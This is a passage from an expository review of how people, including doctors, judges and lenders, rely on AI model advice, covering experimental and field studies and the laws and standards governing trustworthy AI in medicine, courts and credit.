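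Measuring losses by results also avoids exaggerating small problems. If a person and a model are equally bad at a task, the results are the same however often the person follows the model, so a reliance level far from the ideal does no harm.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the first, people judged hotel reviews with help from a model. The model was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by also using the participants' own answers, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and model do better together than the model alone. Telling participants the model's accuracy still helped them more than showing them a heatmap of important words, mainly because they chose better when to follow the model.

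The second was the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people over-rely on the model. On the law school questions, people did follow the model somewhat too often, but this caused very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the model on the wrong questions, so an explanation meant to change people's general trust would address the smaller problem.

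In the third, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. The model's help improved their probability estimates but made little difference to their yes-or-no answers. A study that recorded only one kind of answer could have concluded either that the model helped or that it didn't, depending on which kind it recorded.

The framework needs an agreed score for every outcome, so it suits only decisions that are already well defined, as Benk and Sokol object. It also needs enough data to estimate how likely the person and the model are to be right in each kind of case. When every case is different, as with written reviews, the estimate can end up using hindsight about who was right in each case, which makes the ideal decision-maker look better than anyone could be. Guo and colleagues used such a hindsight estimate in their main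 analysis, but confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious one that groups similar cases.

### Twenty-two studies, mostly of novices

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. They found 22 qualifying peer-reviewed papers among 729 results. They left out the many studies that recorded only trust ratings, accuracy or agreement with a model.

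Even these 22 don't all measure the same thing. Ten use the older approach that counts every case, and ten use Schemmer's. The other two examine whether the technology dominates the user, and label each combination of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. Thirteen report over-reliance but only eight report under-reliance, so there is less evidence about users who reject good advice than about users who accept bad advice.

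Of the studies that tried to improve reliance, seven found a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Methods that make people think before they accept advice, or that offer a second opinion, were among the more successful. Explanations that highlight features or show examples generally made no difference.

The studies had about 309 participants on average, a reasonable size. The bigger weakness is that participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, mostly recruited online, and nearly half the studies gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Most studies also covered only a single session, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes as people get to know a model.

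Some of the tasks imitate high-stakes decisions, such as approving loans or predicting re-arrest, but a participant who turns down an imaginary borrower loses at most a small bonus. The participant also has no customers, employer or years of experience to weigh against the model's advice. These experiments can show that two measures of trust disagree, or that an explanation fails to help beginners, but they are weak evidence about how often a loan officer or a judge will follow a model. The review found only two studies whose participants knew the field or were users of AI.

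## How doctors, judges and lenders use model advice

Professionals can usually reject a model's advice, which researchers call overriding it. An override does not always show distrust. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old with a high risk score. She may think the score is worthless. She may know something it leaves out, such as his mother's plan to drive him to his hearing. Or she may agree that he is risky but think that someone so young deserves another chance.

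Each of these reasons for overriding the advice would lead to a different pattern. If judges have useful private information, the people they release against the advice should behave better than others with the same score. If judges distrust the score but have no such information, those people should behave about as badly as the score predicts. A judge with a different aim, such as leniency to the young, would override the score mostly for the people she wants to favour, even if its predictions were perfect.

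Most of the evidence on how professionals use model advice comes from medicine, where many of the tools are deep networks. The court studies tested simple point scores, and lenders use various kinds of models.

### Radiologists and a chest X-ray network

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. The advice came from CheXpert, a deep network trained on 224,316 images. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of two kinds of abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the network's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the network never uses. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared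 the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The network was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the network's, but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history improved their estimates by 4%, so radiologists have useful information that the network lacks. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

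The average hides two opposite effects. The predictions helped when the network was nearly sure that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

new belief = b × evidence from the network + d × own earlier belief

Each term is a log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease, so separate pieces of evidence can be added together. An ideal reasoner would have a weight of 1 on both the network's prediction (b) and their own opinion (d). The best fit for the radiologists was 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the network far too little weight compared with their own opinion.

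Underweighting the network's prediction can't explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who make only this mistake never do worse on average for seeing the prediction, because they adjust their judgment in the right direction, just not far enough. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image.

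Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the network's estimate is 30%. Only 15% of all patients have the disease, so if the network's estimate were evidence independent of hers, it would be a reason to go above 50%. But if the network usually gives 60% for shadows like this one, its lower estimate is a reason to go below 50%. In 22.5% of readings in the experiment, a radiologist who mistakenly treated the network's evidence as independent would have adjusted her estimate in the wrong direction, and in those readings the network's predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

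Distrust doesn't seem to be the main cause, since only 16% of radiologists in a survey at the end thought the AI was inaccurate. Telling them to trust it more would increase the weight they gave it without correcting the double counting. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists used the network's predictions, most cases should go either to the network alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions. However, the radiologists got little practice with the network, and more training might change this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave too much weight to their own first assessments.

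In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a commercial AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the tool flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the tool was good or stopped checking it as carefully, and the rejection rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

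Some radiologists rejected half of the embolisms the tool flagged, while others rejected almost none. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been right. Some patients were scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed an embolism that the tool had not flagged. In 54% of these follow-up scans, the radiologist and the tool agreed that there was no embolism. Many of the overrides may therefore have been mistakes, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots, and doctors choose which patients to scan again, so those patients may not be typical.

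### Clinicians shown biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how systematically wrong advice affects diagnosis (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*). They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases with chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing problems. Some participants saw predictions from a reasonably good image model, while others saw deliberately biased predictions, such as a high probability of pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the model.

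Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. Advice changed this as follows:

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Yet they reduced the harm by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, so ignorance may be part of the problem. Training does not fully solve it, since in a trial reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, erroneous advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

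Explanations also add little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to be significant.

These clinicians worked through written or stored cases with no patient waiting, and most had little time to learn how a model behaved. Jabbour's experiment shows that a bad model can mislead trained professionals within a few cases, but not how long they would keep following one in a hospital where they saw the consequences.

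### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, measured outcomes for women in an ordinary screening programme. Besides the higher sensitivity already described, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with Transpara, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings.

In the final analysis, Gommers and colleagues mainly examined whether these savings led to more interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's requirement that the rate with AI not exceed the rate without it by more than a set margin. But the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, is too strong. The trial also did not measure overdiagnosis (finding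 cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

The Swedish radiologists did much better with a deep network than those who read chest X-rays for Agarwal and colleagues. One likely reason is how the programme used the network. Its score determined the number of readers, so radiologists didn't have to combine a probability with their own opinion to decide how many were needed. They could also look again at any spot the software marked. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much each part contributed or how often radiologists were right to dismiss a mark.

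### Endoscopists' skill after using AI

A hospital that wants to be able to overrule or switch off a model needs staff who can still do the work without it. Researchers have studied this most closely in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancer. Detection software, usually a deep network, marks suspected growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

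In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

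This doesn't prove that AI makes doctors lose their skills, though many people have taken it as proof. The study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas, but that should have raised the rate. A shorter inspection of the bowel could explain the fall, but the study didn't report how long the doctors took. Doctors found practically as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these matter most for cancer.

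A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before using the software and 39.5% while using it. Once it was removed, they did no better or worse than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly in any phase.

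The two studies may not conflict. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so a modest loss is compatible with both. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it could not detect a loss of skill limited to those. The doctors' habits may have differed too, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped.

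In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) examined 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had the software in half its rooms. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who had been good at it improved. A letter about this study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. The letter attributes this to the software drawing attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a higher detection rate could hide worse care, but the study didn't assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for.

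### Doctors using language models

The models that read X-rays give a probability or a mark, whereas a language model gives advice in sentences and can answer follow-up questions. In an early randomised trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases using the usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, they scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, 92 physicians made decisions about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

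GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far better, so it is more important to know how doctors use their advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that looks up medical literature and cites it in its answers. In their experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

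The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. On the measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, they switched to right advice 64.3% of the time and kept their own right answers when the advice was wrong 64.6% of the time. The two rates would add up to 100% if the physicians had switched equally often for right and wrong advice. They add up to 129%, so the physicians were clearly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

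They did worse at this when they thought a source supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to right advice | Held firm against wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% | 34.8% | 112% |
| None supports it | 34.0% | 92.0% | 126% |

In this study, physicians who thought the citations supported an answer became more willing to switch to it whether or not it was right, even though citations are supposed to help people check answers. The researchers didn't assign this impression at random, so physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources more generously. The 34.8% figure also comes from only 23 cases.

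Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. They randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers a language model that read their notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. They then followed the patients for 14 days to see whose treatment failed.

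Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI but was compatible with no effect, ranging from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. An earlier study of almost the same tool, covering 39,849 visits at the same chain of clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors may barely change the failure rate.

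Clinicians also act on wrong advice in real clinics. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study, also in sixteen Kenyan clinics, in which a language model made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found that no patient had been hurt.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges can add up most risk scores by hand, so opacity is unlikely to be the main reason they override the scores. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2019). For certain nonviolent crimes, the score identified low-risk offenders whom the judge could keep out of prison. The state hoped to divert about a quarter of prison-bound nonviolent offenders.

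Judges responded to the scores by giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Part of the explanation is that judges systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. Being young raised the score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, since many people consider the young less blameworthy.

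These overrides are a poor measure of distrust. A judge could accept every prediction and still sentence a 19-year-old more lightly than a 40-year-old with the same risk. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record the judge's leniency as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' errors in this way.

Virginia introduced its scores everywhere at once, which makes their effect hard to separate from other changes. Kosuke Imai and colleagues evaluated a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial score, only in randomly selected cases. In their 2023 analysis of 1,891 cases, seeing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. There were signs that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

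A later analysis of the same trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), compared the accuracy of the judge's decisions and the score's recommendations. It counted requiring cash bail as right if the defendant would otherwise have missed a hearing or committed a new offence, and as wrong if not. The score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and replacing the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations would have reduced it. The trial covered only one county, and weighting needless bail and missed hearings differently could change the comparison.

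Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reached nearly the opposite result in another American court system (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023). They tested whether judges who overrode a pretrial algorithm did so because they had better information. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could compare strict and lenient judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

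They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made more use of relevant information it lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative details. An average over all the judges would have hidden this group, and a rule against overrides would have stopped their overrides too.

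This study measured misconduct before trial, so the test has the same limit as in Virginia. Overrides that look random as predictions might have another purpose, such as letting a mother stay with her children. If most judges had such aims, they would look like poor forecasters even if they chose their overrides carefully. But a judge who says she overrides the score because she can tell who will come back to court is making a claim about prediction, and the evidence is against that claim for most of these judges.

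### Lenders and credit models

There are fewer experiments on lending. The clearest evidence that lenders' discretion can help comes from Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta (*Machine + Man*, 2020). They worked with a credit platform whose model recommended how much credit to give business customers. Randomly chosen lenders got a slider to adjust the model's assessment, while the others could not change it. The lenders with the slider made better credit decisions, which suggests that they had useful information about their customers that the model lacked.

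Unlike the people who adjusted the bike-rental predictions, these lenders seem to have improved on their model. Private information may explain the difference, because the participants in the bike experiment had none.

Other lenders do worse than an algorithm. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied an American car-loan company that randomly assigned about 140,000 applications to human underwriters or to an algorithm (*Rise of the Machines*). The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 6.8% less likely to default. Its advantage was larger for complicated loans and for loans where the underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. An employee who is paid for making loans may override an algorithm's refusal for reasons unrelated to the borrower's risk, so a bank needs to consider how it pays its staff when interpreting their overrides.

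A score can also change how people work before they see it. In an experiment at a Colombian bank, Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar found that credit committees worked harder and decided more applications when they merely expected a score. Counting only how often the committees changed their minds after seeing the score would miss this benefit.

All these studies measure success from the lender's side. Profit rises when a lender charges more to people who have no better offer, and the car-loan algorithm set higher interest rates. An applicant would want to know whether the lender refused people who would have repaid, but lenders' records usually don't show this.

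### When following the model more often would help

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, and was largest in decision-making tasks. Combinations showed gains in tasks that involved creating something, but the evidence was too uncertain to confirm them.

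In the meta-analysis, the effect of combining people with AI depended most on which performed better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the lenders with the slider and the physicians with GPT-4, but the judge in Dane County was better than the score and did not improve significantly with it. The meta-analysis covers experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, so it includes hardly any modern language models, and many of its participants were not professionals. In an October 2026 review that covers only doctors, Sánchez concludes that AI helps them in well-defined detection tasks but has not been shown to help in open-ended diagnosis. The review is one author's selection of studies, and its conclusion about open-ended diagnosis is based on a single trial.

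In the dermatology experiment, the published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians were right in 82.6%, so they would have gained another five points by always accepting its answer. The experiment used multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Doctors in a clinic don't have a list of options, so following the model more often may not be better there.

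How much radiologists should rely on a model when reading chest X-rays depends on the case. When CheXpert predicted a very low probability of an abnormality, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help, so they should have followed it more. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without its help. The right amount of reliance also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The radiologists' choices suggested that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed abnormality, but a patient who dreads missing a cancer might weigh the two differently.

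In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe or mostly safe. The clinical officers followed only 19.5% fully and 57.3% in part, and the panel considered just 28.4% of their decisions about the advice justified. By the panel's measure, the officers should have followed the advice much more. But they may have known things the panel did not, such as that a patient couldn't afford a test. The trial also can't show whether following the advice more would have made patients healthier.

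Researchers could settle that question by comparing patients' outcomes in a larger trial, but they can't settle the Virginia question the same way. If judges there had followed the score for young defendants, more of the people most likely to reoffend would have been in prison. How much that is worth depends on how far youth should reduce a sentence.

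## What laws and standards require of a trustworthy model

Governments and standards bodies tell hospitals, courts and lenders what they expect of a trustworthy model, sometimes in binding law and sometimes in voluntary advice. An outsider can check some of these requirements, such as a duty to publish an error rate. But nearly all the documents also contain words like "appropriate" or "sufficient" that somebody has to interpret in each case.

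### General principles in Europe and the United States

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose label "trustworthy" Hatherley disputes, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group listed seven requirements:

- People can oversee the system and make their own decisions about using it.
- It is safe and robust, which includes being accurate.
- It protects people's privacy, and its developers handle data properly.
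- It is transparent.
- It treats different groups fairly and doesn't discriminate against any of them.
- It takes account of its effects on society and the environment.
- Someone is answerable for what it does.

The guidelines are voluntary. In 2020 the group added a list of questions that developers can answer about their own systems, but it set no pass mark. It described several forms of human oversight, from a person who can step in on every decision to one who only decides when to use the system. The less oversight people can exercise, the more testing the group wanted. By that standard, Linköping needed more evidence about its network before it dropped the second reader for low-scoring exams, but the group didn't say how much more.

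The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a similar voluntary scheme in 2023, the *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST warns that these characteristics can conflict, for example when the more accurate model is harder to interpret. Measures of fairness can also conflict with each other. NIST leaves organisations to choose the metrics and thresholds, and to decide how much risk to tolerate.

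Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, ask whether a system must follow every such principle to be trusted or only some, and which matter most. They looked for answers in 172 papers that discuss trust alongside AI principles. Of these, 108 were about transparency and explainability. Many assumed that transparency and explainability would build trust, and existing experiments didn't show clearly when they do.

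### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned some of the expert group's principles into law. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, some tools for police and courts, and AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A point score like the PSA might not count as AI, because the Act's definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

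The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The first were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU delayed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit models, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

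When the duties do apply, the most relevant ones will be these:

| Duty | What developers must do | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level, maintain it, and state the level and the metrics in the instructions | Which level is "appropriate" |
| Transparency | Make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and describe its known limits | What is "sufficiently" transparent |
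| Human oversight | Let people monitor the system, override its output and stop it | Whether people can oversee it "effectively" |
| Risk management | Reduce the risks until those that remain are acceptable | What is "acceptable" |

An inspector can check whether the instructions contain an accuracy figure and test whether it is true, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. The transparency duty doesn't require that anyone be able to follow a network's calculation, so an opaque mammogram network could comply if radiologists knew how to interpret a score of 10. Rudin's proposed law would be much stricter.

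Developers must also help the people who oversee a system stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could present training records and an override button as evidence that it meets these requirements, but its doctors might still miss bad advice as often as the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did.

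Another duty addresses the problem in Lipton's example of police forecasts. If a system keeps learning after its release, its developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the data it learns from later. Here too, the Act does not specify how much reduction is enough.

An independent body decides whether the developer of a medical device has complied, while the developer of a credit model assesses its own compliance. European standards should eventually make the vaguer duties more precise, and a developer who follows the standards will be presumed to comply, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The EU postponed the duties partly to give its standards committee time to publish the standards. Until it does, a lender has no official benchmark for "appropriate" accuracy.

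### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must have a "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective. Makers bring most AI-enabled devices to market by showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, so the standard for a new network depends heavily on how well older products perform.

LumineticsCore, the automatic test for diabetic eye disease, had no such predecessor. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported its main trial in 2018. They had decided in advance that the test should detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. These requirements were precise, and anyone with the trial data could check whether the test met them, but choosing 85% was still a judgment about how many patients with the disease a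 test may miss.

Under a law Congress passed in 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't need the FDA's authorisation, provided they can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves and so don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption doesn't cover tools that analyse medical images, such as a neural network that reads mammograms.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on managing a device throughout its life, including monitoring after it goes on sale. The agency considers the draft most relevant to deep learning and neural networks, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025). It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months. Even the final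 version will be a recommendation, so makers will be free to meet the legal standard in another way.

The draft distinguishes two meanings of "validation". Machine learning researchers often use the word for a step in tuning a model, while the FDA uses it for evidence that the finished device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A buyer who sees "validated" in a brochure should therefore ask which meaning the company intends.

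A network can also change after it has passed its tests. The FDA has a final guidance on this, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A maker can submit a plan with its original application that sets out:

- the changes it intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
- what effect they are likely to have

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't have to apply again for each change it describes. For example, a company might plan to retrain a mammogram network on images from a new make of X-ray machine, and to release the update only if the network finds at least as many cancers in a fixed set of test images as before. An inspector could later check whether the company followed the plan. The FDA judges whether the test set is good enough when it reviews the plan.

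Rules for language models that give medical advice are much less developed. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

### Bank models and refused applicants

US bank supervisors have issued guidance on credit models since the 1990s. The main document was a letter known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until April 2026, when the three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

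The new guidance is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and many AI models, but not generative AI or AI agents. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, then monitor it and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get it changed should also examine it, which the regulators call "effective challenge". If a model's theory is hard to evaluate, a bank can measure its interpretability or compare it with other models instead. Vendors' models need the same scrutiny, even when their code is secret.

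Banks set their own performance thresholds, and the Federal Reserve says that failing to follow the model risk guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or become unsafe. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are mainly the bank's own losses and errors. A model that wrongly rejects a small group of good borrowers might cost a bank very little, so the bank could reasonably class it as low risk.

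Another law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives those borrowers some protection. A lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

It is not always obvious which reasons are the principal ones. The official commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, and this can be either the average of people who only just passed or the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different results:

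| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 45 | 60 |
| Debt | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 40 | 35 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 35 points for late payments, 25 for a short credit history and 20 for debt. Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost 50 points for late payments, 40 for debt and 20 for a short history. A lender that gives two reasons would list late payments and the short history under the first method, and late payments and debt under the second. Both answers are accurate, but an applicant can pay off debt and can do little about a short credit history except wait.

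The lender can at least calculate these gaps exactly with a scorecard, but with a deep network it can only estimate how much each factor contributed, and the estimate may be wrong. An official can tell from the refusal letter that the reasons are specific, but not whether they are true.

### Evidence in American courts

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The rule's text has stated this burden explicitly since 2023.

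The rule doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. For example, a police employee might run a face-matching program and present the result in court without knowing how the program works. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four conditions to AI output in such cases. The federal judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised it but decided to study it further rather than move it forward.

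The rule may never be adopted. A letter from the advocacy group LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, mentions a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

The revised draft is still useful as an attempt to spell out what "reliable" means for a model. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would have judges consider, among other things:

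- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether someone can reproduce or audit the output

A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. If nobody can explain this, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But the party could still show reliability with an expert's account of the training and with validation studies that show a low error rate. This is a compromise between Rudin's position and London's, because it treats opacity as a weakness that good testing can make up for. The committee doesn't say how low the error rate has to be.

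Neither rule would help a defendant who wants to challenge a PSA score. The federal rules of evidence don't apply to bail or sentencing decisions, and most defendants are in state courts anyway. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, but not as the deciding factor, and required written warnings to judges about its limits. Idaho and California passed laws in 2019 about scores used before trial. Idaho's law opened the records behind such tools to public inspection, and California's required agencies to validate the tools they use at least every three years.

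### Checking accuracy in a hospital, a court and a bank

Nearly all of these codes require accuracy in some form, and an assessor can check much of it. For a mammogram network, they could recalculate the results and confirm that none of the test images came from the training set, that some came from the make of X-ray machine the hospital uses, and that the testers waited long enough for missed cancers to appear. On the Norwegian exams, with a cut-off score of 10, a company could truthfully declare either that the network was 89.8% accurate or that it caught 83% of cancers. The assessor can confirm both figures, but has to judge which one users need and whether it is high enough.

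For a pretrial score, the assessor can check the arithmetic and compare predictions with local records, but the records don't show whether detained defendants would have come to court. Suppose that 1,000 defendants have the same score, and that the court releases 600, of whom 180 (30%) miss a hearing. If all 400 detained defendants would have come to court, the rate for the whole group is 18%, and if none of them would have, it is 58%. Validating the score on more cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. The assessor would need evidence about defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain, like that used by Angelova and colleagues.

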